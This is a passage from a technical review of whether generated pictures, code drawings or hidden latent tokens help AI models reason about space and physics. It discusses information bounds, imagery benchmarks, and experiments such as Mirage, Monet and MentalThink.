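The mutual information I(X ; Y) is the average number of bits that X reveals about Y. The first term in the brackets is what the observations reveal about the hidden states. The second is how much the next step depends on those states and on the earlier reasoning, or roughly the information it requires. An ideal reasoner who already knew the states would learn nothing more from pictures of them, so pictures can help only by carrying information about the states. That information has to get from the states into the pictures and from the pictures into the next step, so the gain can't exceed the smaller of the two terms.

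### A worked example

Suppose a cup is equally likely to be in any of the four compartments of a closed cupboard, and a robot's next step is to reach into the right one. The robot needs two bits of information about the scene to do this. Someone who can see inside gives it one of three observations.

| Observation | Bits it reveals about the scene | Bits the next step needs | Cap on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
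| Sentence: "It's on the left" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rough sketch | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Photorealistic image | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The sentence leaves two compartments to choose from, while the sketch marks the right one. The photorealistic image marks it too, and adds eight bits about the cup's glaze, the lighting and the grain of the wood. The robot needs none of these, so on this bound the image can't beat the sketch. (The caps are only caps. A sentence about the colour of the cup also reveals something about the scene, and would be no help at all.)

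The image has five times as many bits that could be wrong. If the person drawing gets each bit right 99% of the time, the sketch will be entirely correct about 98% of the time and the image only about 90%. In Theorem 1, a mistake about the glaze adds to the world-modelling error just as a mistake about the compartment does. Whether it also makes the answer wrong depends on how later steps use it. Su and colleagues worry that errors in dense visual information spread in unusually damaging ways. They imagine a model that zooms in on a picture to find out what a product is made of. If it picks the wrong region, it may write a plausible analysis of wood grain and varnish that has nothing to do with the product.

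Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sketch, Don't Paint*, found something close to the cupboard example in a real model. They gave 600 mazes to ThinkMorph, a version of BAGEL trained to mix text with generated pictures, and it drew a route through each maze before answering. With its usual 49 denoising steps, it solved 72.2% of them. With eight steps, which produce a rough picture in which the route is already visible, it solved 69.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. With one step, it solved 39.0%. The steps after the eighth mostly added texture that wasn't needed for the answer.

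Detailed pictures lowered ThinkMorph's accuracy on V*, a test of questions about small objects in large photographs. It got 58.1% right with fully rendered pictures, 64.4% with eight-step sketches and 64.9% with no picture. Perhaps a clear drawing of the wrong thing misleads a model more than a blurry one.

### Where the argument falls short

Theorem 1 gives only a ceiling on the error, so a method with a lower ceiling can still have a higher error. For example, one method may have a ceiling of three bits and an actual error of half a bit, while another has a ceiling of two bits and an actual error of one and a half. The ceiling is loose because it includes every mistake in the chain, even those that don't affect the answer.

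The two theorems are also less closely connected than they look. Theorem 1 is about how far the model is from the ideal reasoner, and Theorem 2 is about how uncertain the ideal next step is. Even if the ideal probabilities were spread evenly over four options, a model could match them exactly and have zero reasoning error. Wu and colleagues connect the theorems by saying that uncertainty is closely related to how much data a model needs to learn a step, which is plausible, but neither proof establishes it.

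A bigger problem is that Theorem 2 assumes correct observations. In the cupboard example, the person drawing could see inside. A model imagining the inside of a closed cupboard can't. If nothing in the question indicates where the cup is, its drawing will show the wrong compartment three times out of four. The model computes the drawing from the question, its weights and random noise, none of which contains the missing fact. The weights may contain the general knowledge that people tend to keep cups on the lower shelf, but that knowledge was available before the model drew anything.

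Training can hide this problem. In ThinkMorph-SSL, the model that writes the training examples is given pictures from a renderer or a camera and instructed not to describe them as supplied from outside. A model that learns from such examples may treat its own drawings as equally reliable. Bad drawings can do harm. Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* that adding a generated picture lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average.

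Wu and colleagues prove that the gain is zero when the starting image reveals the whole state and each action has only one possible result. The image and the actions then determine every later state, so an ideal reasoner could already work out anything a picture of a later state would show. They use this result to explain why drawing did not help their models with simple mazes.

But the paper-folding task belongs to the same case, because the question shows every fold and the position of the punch, which together determine the number of holes. Wu and colleagues' models still did better at the task when they drew, and Theorem 2 can't explain why.

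Lu and colleagues' maze results are just as puzzling from this point of view. When they prevented ThinkMorph from drawing, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 24.2%, even though it had been given the whole maze. Replacing the drawing with a blank grey canvas gave 23.5%, and replacing it with a copy of the maze gave 27.3%, so the model needed the route in the drawing, not just any image. This doesn't prove that solving a maze requires a picture, because ThinkMorph had learned to work out its route by drawing, and a model that had learned to do so in words might not need one.

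### Information that a limited reader can use

Both theorems rely on Shannon's information theory, which assumes a reader who can do any calculation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses an encrypted message to illustrate the problem with this assumption. A reader with unlimited computing power could break the code, so for that reader the message contains as much information as the plain text, but it is almost worthless to anyone else.

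Xu and colleagues therefore replace the all-powerful reader with a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as neural networks of a certain size. The reader's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is

Hᵥ(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any predictor f in V achieves

where f[X](Y) is the probability that f gives to the true Y. The usable information in X is the amount by which seeing X improves the best prediction:

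Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this becomes Shannon's mutual information again.

Suppose a reader can count holes but can't reflect them across a crease, and the answer is equally likely to be one, two, four or eight. The drawings of the folds and the picture of the opened sheet each contain two bits of Shannon information about the answer. The drawings always show a single hole, so they contain no usable information for this reader, while the picture contains two usable bits because the reader can count its holes.

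Computation can therefore increase usable information. This looks like a breach of a well-known theorem, the data processing inequality, by which no computation on a message can increase its mutual information with anything else. But *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that there is no contradiction, since the computation only makes existing information easier to use. For a visual thought, the relevant quantity is what *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls usable conditional information, which leaves out whatever the reader could already get from elsewhere:

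Hᵥ(next step | text so far) − Hᵥ(next step | text so far, picture)

This gain can be large even when the starting image and the actions determine everything and the Shannon gain is zero, so it could explain why drawing helps with paper folding. An experimenter can measure it by training the same kind of reader with and without the pictures and comparing their predictions. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates are reliable, given enough data, if the family V is not too complex.

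But usable information measures how much easier a picture makes the problem for its reader, and leaves out the work of producing the picture. Drawing helps a model overall only if it can draw the unfolded sheet more reliably than it can work out the holes in text. That could well be true of a model like BAGEL, which has separate weights for generating images, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

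The measure also understates the harm bad pictures can do. Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore the input, so usable information can't be negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that it can be negative in a single case, meaning the predictor would have done better without the input. But a real model may not be the best predictor in its family, and may fail to ignore a picture it should ignore, as in ThinkMorph's losses on the V* benchmark.

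*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and distinguishes between the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data and the randomness it can't predict. One of its examples is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, starting with simple rules and no human games. By the usual measures of information, it learned almost nothing. But for a learner with limited computing power, working through the consequences of the rules created a great deal to learn. The paper also notes that a photograph with its pixels shuffled contains a lot of information in Shannon's sense but teaches a model nothing. The number of bits in an imagined picture is therefore a poor guide to its value.

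### Why equivalent diagrams and sentences differ

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, had made a similar distinction for problems that people solve on paper. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a solver can infer all the information in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A diagram and a list of sentences can contain the same information but differ greatly in how easily a solver can draw inferences from them.

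Their simplest example has two weights hanging from three pulleys. The first weight hangs from a rope that goes over pulley A and down to the second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which goes over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C also helps hold up the second weight. How heavy is the second weight if everything balances?

If the first weight is 1, the rope over pulley A pulls with a force of 1 on each side, so the rope that holds up pulley A carries 2. That rope pulls up on both sides of pulley C, so pulley C supports 4. The second weight hangs from pulley C and from the far end of the first rope, so it must be 4 + 1 = 5.

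Larkin and Simon counted the work of a program that solves this problem in seven steps. When the facts were in a list, the program had to keep searching it for the ropes and pulleys that each step involved, and it examined 138 items in total. The last step alone took 31, because the program had to check that no other rope held the second weight. Larkin and Simon then kept the rules of physics the same but attached a location to each fact, as a diagram does, and let the program read everything at one location at once. After each step, the facts it needed next were at the same location or an adjacent one, so it hardly had to search.

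In Larkin and Simon's second example, two lines cross between a pair of parallel lines, one bisecting the other's segment, and the task is to prove that the resulting triangles are congruent. The difficulty here is recognising the parts of the figure. The problem statement doesn't list the triangles' sides and angles, so a program working from sentences has to construct them. Their program began with 15 items and took 41 steps to add 78 more, all describing what a person sees in the diagram with almost no effort. It needed only five steps for the geometry itself.

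Larkin and Simon concluded that the advantage of diagrams is computational, and that only solvers who know how to use a diagram benefit from it. They used this to explain why physics students who haven't learned to make inferences from diagrams see little point in drawing them. They also speculated that mental images work like less detailed diagrams. For example, if you imagine a rectangle and its two diagonals, the image already includes the point where they cross, so you don't have to infer it.

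### The visual superiority hypothesis

Wu and colleagues' visual superiority hypothesis is that, for reasoning about the physical world, generated images give a model more information and knowledge to work with than its own verbal descriptions do. They argue that images provide more information because words are often ambiguous and some things, such as the outline of a half-unfolded sheet, are very hard to describe. They argue that images provide more knowledge because people learn much of what they know about the physical world by seeing. Somebody can sketch the path of a thrown ball without calculating a parabola. The internet likewise has plenty of visual demonstrations of paper folding but few detailed verbal descriptions of how the paper moves.

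A further theorem supports the argument about knowledge. Suppose a model learns first from a large body of data P and then from *n* examples of a new task Q. With high probability, its error on the new task exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

2ε + L · max[ 0, √(4 · TV(P, Q) / μ) − r ]

TV(P, Q) measures how different the two kinds of data are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The term ε is the error from having only *n* examples, and it is larger when what the model must learn is more complex. The radius *r* limits how far the second round of training can move the weights, and L and μ describe how steeply the error changes as the weights move. Images are more complex than words, which raises ε, but they can still be the better choice if the model's earlier training on images was much closer to the new task than its training on text.

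The theorem applies to any kind of data, so the hypothesis depends on the further claim that pretraining on images is closer to physical tasks. Finzi and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since they describe training on text as transferring more broadly than training on images. But text could transfer better to most tasks and still be worse for folding paper. Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that people with aphantasia do worse at visual search. This is weak support, because people doing visual search have the picture in front of them. People with aphantasia are also at least as accurate as others at mental rotation, which is a much better test of simulation.

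Even if generated images are more informative, they may not improve the answers. Theorem 2 limits the gain to what the next step needs, and Wu and colleagues accept that too much detail can be harmful. Balaban and Ullman's split between physics and graphics suggests that the next step often needs only positions and movements, which a system can update without rendering anything. Similar reasoning leads some researchers to build world models that predict features instead of pixels. Luo and colleagues object that robot controllers that plan with a physics engine alone transfer poorly to the real world, partly because the engine never quite matches it. In terms of Theorem 2, the engine's description of the scene sometimes lacks information that the next step needs. That is a good reason to use richer descriptions, though not necessarily pictures.

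Another possibility is that pictures are useful mainly in training. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) describes a method that moves visual reasoning into text, so the finished model produces no intermediate images. This avoids errors from generating images and from switching between images and words.

Larkin and Simon's programs are a further difficulty for the hypothesis, because none of them used pictures. Their "diagrams" were lists of symbols with locations attached, and in the pulley problem the locations were enough to remove nearly all the searching. Pictures do help with the geometry problem, but only if the solver can recognise angles and triangles easily, as people can. A language model can write locations as a grid of characters, a table of coordinates or a short program, so it may get much of the benefit of a diagram without drawing one.

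## Tests of models that reason only in words or code

If written locations can serve much of the purpose of a diagram, a language model should be able to solve some imagery puzzles without drawing anything. Experiments seem to conflict. In one, models beat people at a task that psychologists had thought required mental pictures. In others, models released at about the same time did little better than chance on puzzles that people find easy. Much of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks, especially in how much a model has to measure or compare in a picture before it can start reasoning.

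### Letter puzzles in words

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) adapted puzzles by Finke and colleagues in which people combined letters into objects. They reworded 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones, so that the answers could not have been in the models' training data. Each new item has two to four steps. In one, the solver imagines two lowercase o's side by side and touching, adds a third o on top and a v underneath, and names the result. Balloons, a bouquet and an ice cream are all reasonable answers. A hundred adults each heard 15 of the items as recordings ("Imagine a B, as in Bravo") and answered without drawing, while the models received the instructions as text.

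A solver could work out the umbrella puzzle, a D on its side with a J below it, using only words and numbers. Suppose the straight stroke of the D runs from (0, −1) to (0, 1) and the curve bulges out to (1, 0). A quarter turn to the left moves every point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*). The stroke now lies flat between (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the curve peaks at (0, 1), making a dome. The J hangs from the middle of the flat edge and ends in a hook. If the solver turns the D the wrong way, the curve ends up at the bottom and the figure is a bowl on a stick. The solver can do this arithmetic without a picture, but to identify the result it must know that a dome on a hooked stick looks like an umbrella.

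Because many items have several good answers, McCarty and Morales recruited 376 other people as graders. Each grader saw a drawing of the intended figure and rated how well it represented an answer, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These graders were too generous to literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, so the two researchers also graded all 1,911 distinct answers themselves. Their grades count for half of the final score. The table gives each score as a share of the maximum points, not as a percentage of correct answers. Even an answer that everybody rated "not at all" earned one point out of five.

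| Solver | 12 original items | 48 new items | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63% | 53% | 55% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 61% | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 77% | 65% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74% | 48% | 53% |
| o3, drawing each step | 56% | 55% | 55% |

People averaged 54.7%, so o3 was about nine points ahead and GPT-5 about twelve. Memorised answers can't explain o3's lead, which came entirely from the new items. Memorised answers may explain part of Claude Opus 4.1's score, which was 26 points lower on the new items than on the old ones, while people's was 10 points lower.

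In the first version of the paper, McCarty and Morales tested these differences as if every point were a separate observation, which made the differences look more certain than they are. In a revised version, they compared whole answers and added Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On the five-point scale, people averaged 2.85, o3 3.13, GPT-5 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. Because they were making 18 comparisons, they set a strict threshold of *p* < 0.0028. GPT-5's lead over people meets that threshold, but o3's, at *p* = 0.0067, does not.

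Cutting GPT-5's reasoning effort to the minimum lowered its average score from 3.35 to 2.04, well below the human average. We would expect this drop if the model does the rotating and attaching in its chain of thought, although the extra forward passes in longer reasoning might help by themselves.

When McCarty and Morales had o3 draw a picture of each step with OpenAI's image generator, GPT-image-1, and use the pictures in its answer, its score fell by 8.8 percentage points, to roughly the human level. Drawing made no significant difference to the scores of two weaker models. Image generators often make mistakes when they combine parts, so the result may be due more to bad drawings than to drawing itself.

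Models and people may solve the puzzles differently even when their average scores are similar. In a conference abstract, *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, McCarty and Morales (2026) report that people and models made radically different mistakes on a large proportion of the items. The models agreed with one another more than people did, but individual human answers often got higher ratings. People said 54 times that they didn't know, while the models always gave an answer.

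### When the puzzle is a picture

*Hyperphantasia* (Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Its benchmark has 1,200 puzzles of four kinds, all with images, at three levels of difficulty. In Seven Segments, the solver sees a grid of numbered dots, reads a list of dots to connect, and names the number that the lines would form. In Connect the Dots, the solver recognises an object from dots along its outline. In the other two kinds, the solver sees part of a triangle's edge or part of a thrown ball's path, and chooses which of four marked points the edge or path will reach. The table gives accuracy on the easy and hard versions.

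| Puzzle | People | o4-mini | Gemini 3 Pro | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Segments | 100% / 100% | 83% / 85% | 98% / 96% | 0% |
| Connect the Dots | 99% / 95% | 90% / 64% | 99% / 68% | 25% |
| Straight edge | 100% / 89% | 43% / 23% | 42% / 43% | 25% |
| Thrown ball | 100% / 52% | 35% / 33% | 30% / 24% | 25% |

(Sepehri and colleagues tried several Seven Segments puzzles, found them trivial, and entered 100% for people without a formal test.)

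These two groups' results are compatible because their tasks differ, although *MentisOculi* (2026), another benchmark for mental imagery in models, presents the groups as being on opposite sides of a dispute. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on the letter puzzles and was almost perfect on Seven Segments, yet it did no better than chance on the hard thrown-ball problems. Seven Segments is almost a puzzle in words, because the prompt lists the connections. For example, if the dots in the first column are 0, 1 and 2 from top to bottom, and those in the second are 3, 4 and 5, then lines from 0 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5 make a 7. A solver can look that up in a table of digits. When Sepehri and colleagues removed the image and described the grid in text, o4-mini scored 88%, slightly better than with the image. The thrown-ball task, however, requires precise measurements from a picture.

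Some models had trouble even with finished drawings. Sepehri and colleagues drew the connecting lines into the easy Seven Segments images, which left nothing to imagine. GPT-4o's score rose from 3% to 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 51% to 98%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three open models still got 0%. Those four failed at reading the picture, so we can't tell from their scores whether they can imagine one.

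Training can raise the low scores of models that output only text. Sepehri and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on a small open model with seven billion parameters. Training on a mixture of easy and medium thrown-ball puzzles raised its accuracy on the hard ones from 18% to 44%, not far below the human score of 52%. Training only on the easy straight-edge puzzles raised accuracy at that level from 27% to 95%, but the model had merely learned to pick the point nearest the visible line, and it solved only 9% of the medium puzzles.

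Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, argue that leading models have "functional aphantasia". They gave models 40 puzzles, each showing a stack of cubes and three other stacks, and the models had to pick the one that could not be made by rotating the original. GPT-5.2 got 50%, and the other models they tested got 40% or less. People get about 79%, and guessing would give 33%.

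Hayashi and Hirata then gave GPT-5.2 a tool so that it did not have to imagine the rotations itself. The tool stored each stack in three dimensions, rotated it on a command such as "left:30", and returned a picture of the new view. Over ten runs, GPT-5.2 scored between 50% and 62.5%, which is at most five more puzzles than it solved unaided. Its score rose to as much as 97.5% when it could also reset each stack to a standard position. Matching stacks then looked identical, so it only had to compare pictures.

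GPT-5.2 seemed unable to follow a rotation from one picture to the next. When the researchers turned an object by 15 degrees in each of six directions, the model named the direction correctly only once, and it answered "right" four times. It rotated one stack to match another in only 14 of 80 attempts. VGGT, a specialised model that recovers camera positions from photographs, found the right rotation in 41 of the same 80 cases. Because VGGT is also a transformer, Hayashi and Hirata blame the general models' training rather than their architecture.

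Aphantasia is a misleading name for this problem, even as a metaphor, which is how Hayashi and Hirata use it. People with aphantasia see normally and are accurate at mental rotation. GPT-5.2 had almost the opposite difficulty, since an outside program did the rotating and the model still could not use what it was shown.

Giving models exactly the same problem in words and in pictures would be useful but is hard to do. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) tried this with a range of spatial tests, but its text version of mental rotation used only flat shapes and a few permitted turns, while the picture version used solid objects. Any difference between the two scores therefore reflects both the change in format and the easier text puzzle.

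### Drawing in code

Writing code for a drawing is a middle way between describing a scene and generating an image of it. The model lists shapes with exact positions, and an ordinary program draws them. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MentalThink*, trained a vision-language model to do this while it reasons, using SVG, a standard format for graphics built from lines, circles and other simple shapes. In each round, the model writes some reasoning and, optionally, a drawing in SVG. The rendered picture goes back to the model along with the code, and the model can then answer or draw again, for up to five rounds. In one example, the model laid out a room around a television and a table, then corrected a wrong assumption about which way the user was facing and changed which things were on the left and right.

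Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate about 200,000 examples. A quarter of these taught it to relate images to SVG, another quarter contained SVG drawings within a chain of reasoning, and the rest were general exercises in spatial perception. In the second stage, the model worked through problems using reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the reward depended on whether its answer was correct, and one quarter on whether the renderer could draw its code.

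Accuracy rose from 36% to 76% on MindCube, which tests whether a model can piece together a scene from a few views, and from 31% to 55% on VSIBench, which has questions about sizes, distances and directions in rooms. GPT-5 scored 56% on MindCube and 55% on VSIBench. But the reinforcement learning used questions from the training portions of both benchmarks, so the model had already trained on similar questions. The model also improved from 27% to 39% on SpatialViz, the benchmark from which Hayashi and Hirata took their cube stacks, but hardly improved on MMSI.

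On VSIBench, the SVG examples added about 13 points, the general exercises another 9.5, and reinforcement learning only one more, so a good part of the improvement had nothing to do with drawing. The best evidence for SVG itself is a smaller experiment in which Lin and colleagues kept the teacher model, inputs and supervision the same and changed only the form of the intermediate steps. Reasoning with SVG scored 57.8% on MindCube, compared with 42.5% for plain text and 41.1% for boxes marking where the objects were. Boxes also give positions, so positions alone can't explain SVG's advantage.

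Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that the model seldom revises its drawings, though the researchers emphasise that it inspects and revises them. It used SVG on 63.7% of the harder questions and took 1.64 turns on average, counting an immediate answer as one turn. That is about one extra turn for each question on which it used SVG, so it usually drew once and then answered. It's also unclear how much the picture matters, because the code in the model's context already gives the position of every shape. An experimenter could test this by keeping the code and withholding the picture.

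### Running a simulation in code

An SVG renderer draws what the code specifies, so the picture is guaranteed to match the state the model has described, even if that state includes a cup hanging in mid-air. To predict what will happen next, a model can instead write and run a program that applies the laws of motion to the scene. This guarantees that each new state follows from the last according to the program's rules.

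The thrown balls in *Hyperphantasia* would suit such a program. Suppose a model reads three points off the visible arc, with heights of 3, 4 and 4 at distances of 0, 1 and 2. Only one parabola passes through all three:

*y* = 3 + 1.5*x* − 0.5*x*²

It reaches the ground at about *x* = 4.4. If the model misreads the last height as 4.2, the same program gives a landing point of *x* = 5.0. An error of 0.2 in reading the picture becomes an error of 0.6 in the answer, even though the calculation is exact both times. The model could run the program many times with slightly different readings and measure how widely the landing points spread, as the theory of noisy simulation supposes that people do.

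The cube stacks are even simpler. A program can store each stack as a list of coordinates, rotate one stack through all 24 orientations that keep its cubes lined up with the axes, and check whether any of them gives the same list as the other stack. Hayashi and Hirata's tool contained this geometry but returned only pictures, so GPT-5.2 had to compare the stacks visually, which it did badly. With code, the model would still need to read the original pictures correctly, but it would not have to judge a rotated view.

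Simulator code works well as a form of imagination for scenes that somebody can specify, such as blocks, balls, gears and pulleys. It is much less useful for a crumpled shirt or a spilled drink, where the outcome depends on many unknown quantities. The model's code may also contain the wrong rules, for instance by leaving out friction, and the program will still run and give a precise answer.

### What a score can't reveal about format

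The letter puzzles are good evidence that a solver can pass a standard imagery test without producing a picture. Further evidence comes from one of McCarty and Morales's participants, who came fifth out of the hundred people despite having the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images.

How the models solve the puzzles is less certain. McCarty and Morales think the models probably reason with something like descriptions, partly because they answered better when they reasoned more in text. But they also think the models might extract a spatial layout from the words. A model that outputs only text can still have learned from millions of images, and the companies behind the best models don't disclose enough about their design to rule this out.

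Comparisons of models trained with and without images have so far been inconclusive. On the letter puzzles, the open model Qwen 3 averaged 1.58 and its vision-language version averaged 1.99, but the difference was not significant. Sepehri and colleagues found that three text-only models scored 0% on the text version of Seven Segments, and attribute this to a lack of visual training. However, three of the four vision-language models they tested on it also scored 0% or 1%.

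A score doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because different internal processes can produce the same answer. It may not even show that a model used the picture. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* covers a Stanford study in which leading models kept 70% to 80% of their performance on common image benchmarks when the researchers left out the images. Mistakes are more informative than scores. If a model answers "bowl" to the umbrella puzzle, for example, it probably turned the D the wrong way, but it could have made that mistake as easily with coordinates as with an image.

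To learn more about the format, researchers have to look inside the model. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact such as a position in a maze from the model's hidden layers, but a probe may find information that the model never uses. A better test is to change the model's internal state and see whether its answers change. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes such a test on Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model. The researchers altered its internal vectors along one direction that they associate with vision and language, and its accuracy on easy mental rotation problems, given entirely as text, fell from 78% to 23%. Equally large changes in random directions lowered accuracy by about seven points on average. The model was therefore using something more specific than general reasoning ability to rotate the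 shapes, and the effect is hard to explain if visual training played no part. But what it used may not be laid out like a picture, since the same direction could carry abstract relations such as "left of".

Another approach is to build a model whose format is known in advance. Magnan and Kozlowski (2026), in *The Missing Root*, added a workspace for objects to a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. For each object, the workspace stores five numbers for its position, rotation and size, and 32 for its outline. It stores no pixels. The model creates and moves objects by updating these numbers, then answers questions about the scene in words.

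If a prompt places a triangle at −0.6 and a cup at 0.2, then tells the model to move the triangle 0.8 to the right, any language model could calculate −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 and answer that the triangle is in the cup, without consulting a workspace. Magnan and Kozlowski prevent this by hiding all the earlier text just before the model answers, so it has access only to the question and the final state of the objects. An experimenter can also overwrite that state with zeros or random values and check that the answers become wrong. By this standard, the model relies on an internal layout, though so far only for shapes in two dimensions.

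## Tests of models that reason with hidden visual tokens

Magnan and Kozlowski decided in advance what every number in their model's workspace would mean. Most researchers who want a model to imagine a scene without drawing it have instead fed the model's hidden state back to it as input, and trained it in the hope that this state would carry visual content. The trained models usually score higher than the ones they started from. But when other researchers replaced the hidden states with random numbers, most of the scores barely changed.

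### How a model stops writing words

The hidden state is a vector of a few thousand numbers, which the model would normally convert into a word. Using it as a latent visual token instead takes four steps:

1. The model writes words as usual until it outputs a special start marker.
2. The program feeds the last hidden state straight back in as the next input, without picking a word.
3. The next pass produces a new hidden state, which goes back in the same way. This usually continues for a fixed number of passes, often between four and 16.
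4. The program inserts an end marker, and the model returns to writing words.

*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) writes the order as

question and image → start marker → z₁, z₂, …, z_K → end marker → answer

where each z is one latent token. A token can depend on the image, the question and the tokens before it, but never on the answer that follows.

A vision-language model can accept these vectors because it already takes in image patches in the same form. But the loop itself doesn't make them visual, so any visual content has to come from training.

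### How Mirage learns its tokens

In Mirage, Yang and colleagues supply that content with a helper image for each training problem. For a maze, this is the map with the correct route drawn in red arrows. For a jigsaw puzzle, it is a candidate piece placed beside the incomplete picture. A larger vision-language model receives the problem, the answer and the helper image, and writes a chain of thought that refers to the image at some point.

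In the first stage of training, an encoder turns the helper image into patch vectors and averages them down to four. If the image had 400 patches, for example, each of the four would be an average of 100. The model learns to write the words that come before the image, then to produce four hidden states that point in the same directions as the four averages, then to write the remaining words. The training loss is

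L = L_visual + 0.1 · L_text

L_visual gets smaller as the hidden states line up with their targets, and L_text gets smaller as the model predicts the words better.

The second stage drops L_visual. The model now generates its own four tokens and continues writing from them, and training scores only the words. Because the tokens are continuous numbers, training can trace an error in a later word back through them and adjust them in whatever way makes the words more accurate. At test time the model has no helper image.

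Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 examples per task. The table shows the model's accuracy on two maze tasks: predicting the outcome of a given series of moves and planning a safe route.

| What the model trained on | Predicting the outcome | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 32% | 6% |
| Answers only | 83% | 72% |
| Written reasoning | 84% | 47% |
| Answers, with latent tokens | 86% | 76% |
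| Written reasoning, with latent tokens | 87% | 58% |

Adding the tokens to written reasoning raised the score on the planning task by 11 points, but written reasoning had lowered it by 25. The model with tokens scored four points higher than the best model without them. Its lead was one to three points on geometry, jigsaw and spatial relations. A smaller model with three billion parameters gained up to nine points.

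Skipping the first stage lowered planning accuracy from 58% to 52%, still five points better than written reasoning without hidden visual tokens. So nearly half of the 11-point gain did not require helper images. Skipping the second stage lowered accuracy to 21%. Yang and colleagues also plotted the hidden tokens and found them close to the vectors for images and far from those for words. This is weak evidence of imagination, because a token can resemble pictures in general without encoding anything about the particular maze being solved.

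### What later designs use as targets

*Latent Visual Reasoning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, LVR, that doesn't need helper images. It is trained on photographs in which somebody has drawn a box around the region that matters for the question. The model learns to produce hidden states that reproduce the encoder's vectors for the patches inside the box. LVR scored 71.7% on MMVP, a test of visual detail, compared with 66.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. However, its targets represent parts of a photograph the model has already been given, so this is closer to paying attention than to imagining.

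Averaging patches blurs their detail, and a model may memorise the words that follow the tokens instead of using the tokens. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to solve both problems in *Monet*. They kept only training problems that a small model got wrong with the original image and a larger model got right with only the helper image. Their model then learns in three stages. First, it is trained on reasoning that includes the helper images, because an untrained model tends to ignore them. Second, a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, is given the helper image, while in the student only the latent tokens have access to it. The student learns to produce latent tokens that make its internal representations of the words describing the key observation match the teacher's. Third, the model learns to produce those tokens without the helper image.

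Monet's last step is reinforcement learning, which ordinarily works by changing the probabilities of words. A hidden vector has no such probability, so Wang and colleagues treat each one as a draw from a bell curve centred on the vector the updated model would produce. The quantity that training raises or lowers is

r = exp(−‖z_old − z_new‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the curve. After a correct answer, training raises *r*, which pulls the new token towards the old one.

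Monet raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V*, the test of small objects in large photographs, from 76.4% to 83.3%. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without latent tokens, reached 81.7%, so the data seems to account for about five of the seven points. On VisualPuzzles, which has abstract puzzles unlike those in training, Monet scored 35.0% and ordinary fine-tuning 34.0%.

Two other designs give the model a fixed set of extra tokens after the question, so it doesn't have to generate them one at a time. In *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) use 16 such tokens and no helper images, boxes or written reasoning. During the first stage of training, neither the question nor the answer can access the image directly. Visual information can reach the answer only through the tokens, which therefore have to carry it if the model is to answer well. The second stage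 restores normal access. On nine visual tasks, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples by an average of 6.2, 3.4 and 5.6 points for three different models. (More than half of the last figure comes from a single task, on which accuracy rose by 27 points.)

*Mull-Tokens* (Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2025) lets each token carry either words or visual content. In a warm-up stage, the token learns to predict the next word of a worked solution or to match the vector of the solution's next picture. The model then gets 20 tokens and trains only on final answers. It averaged 53.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for a model trained on answers alone.

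Ray and colleagues also tested a version of Mirage's approach, which alternates written reasoning with visual tokens. It averaged 50.5%, slightly below a model trained on answers alone. On BLINK, a collection of perception and spatial tasks, the gap was 2.2 points. The Mirage-style model rarely switched to visual tokens, and its accuracy on BLINK fell by a further 2% when the researchers forced it to switch. Even after a visual token, its text tended to drift away from what was in the picture.

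### Do the tokens affect the answer?

To find out whether latent tokens do any work, *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* treats reasoning as a causal chain:

X → Z → Y

X is the image and question, Z is the latent tokens, and Y is the answer. If the model reasons through its tokens, then changing X should change Z, and changing Z should change Y.

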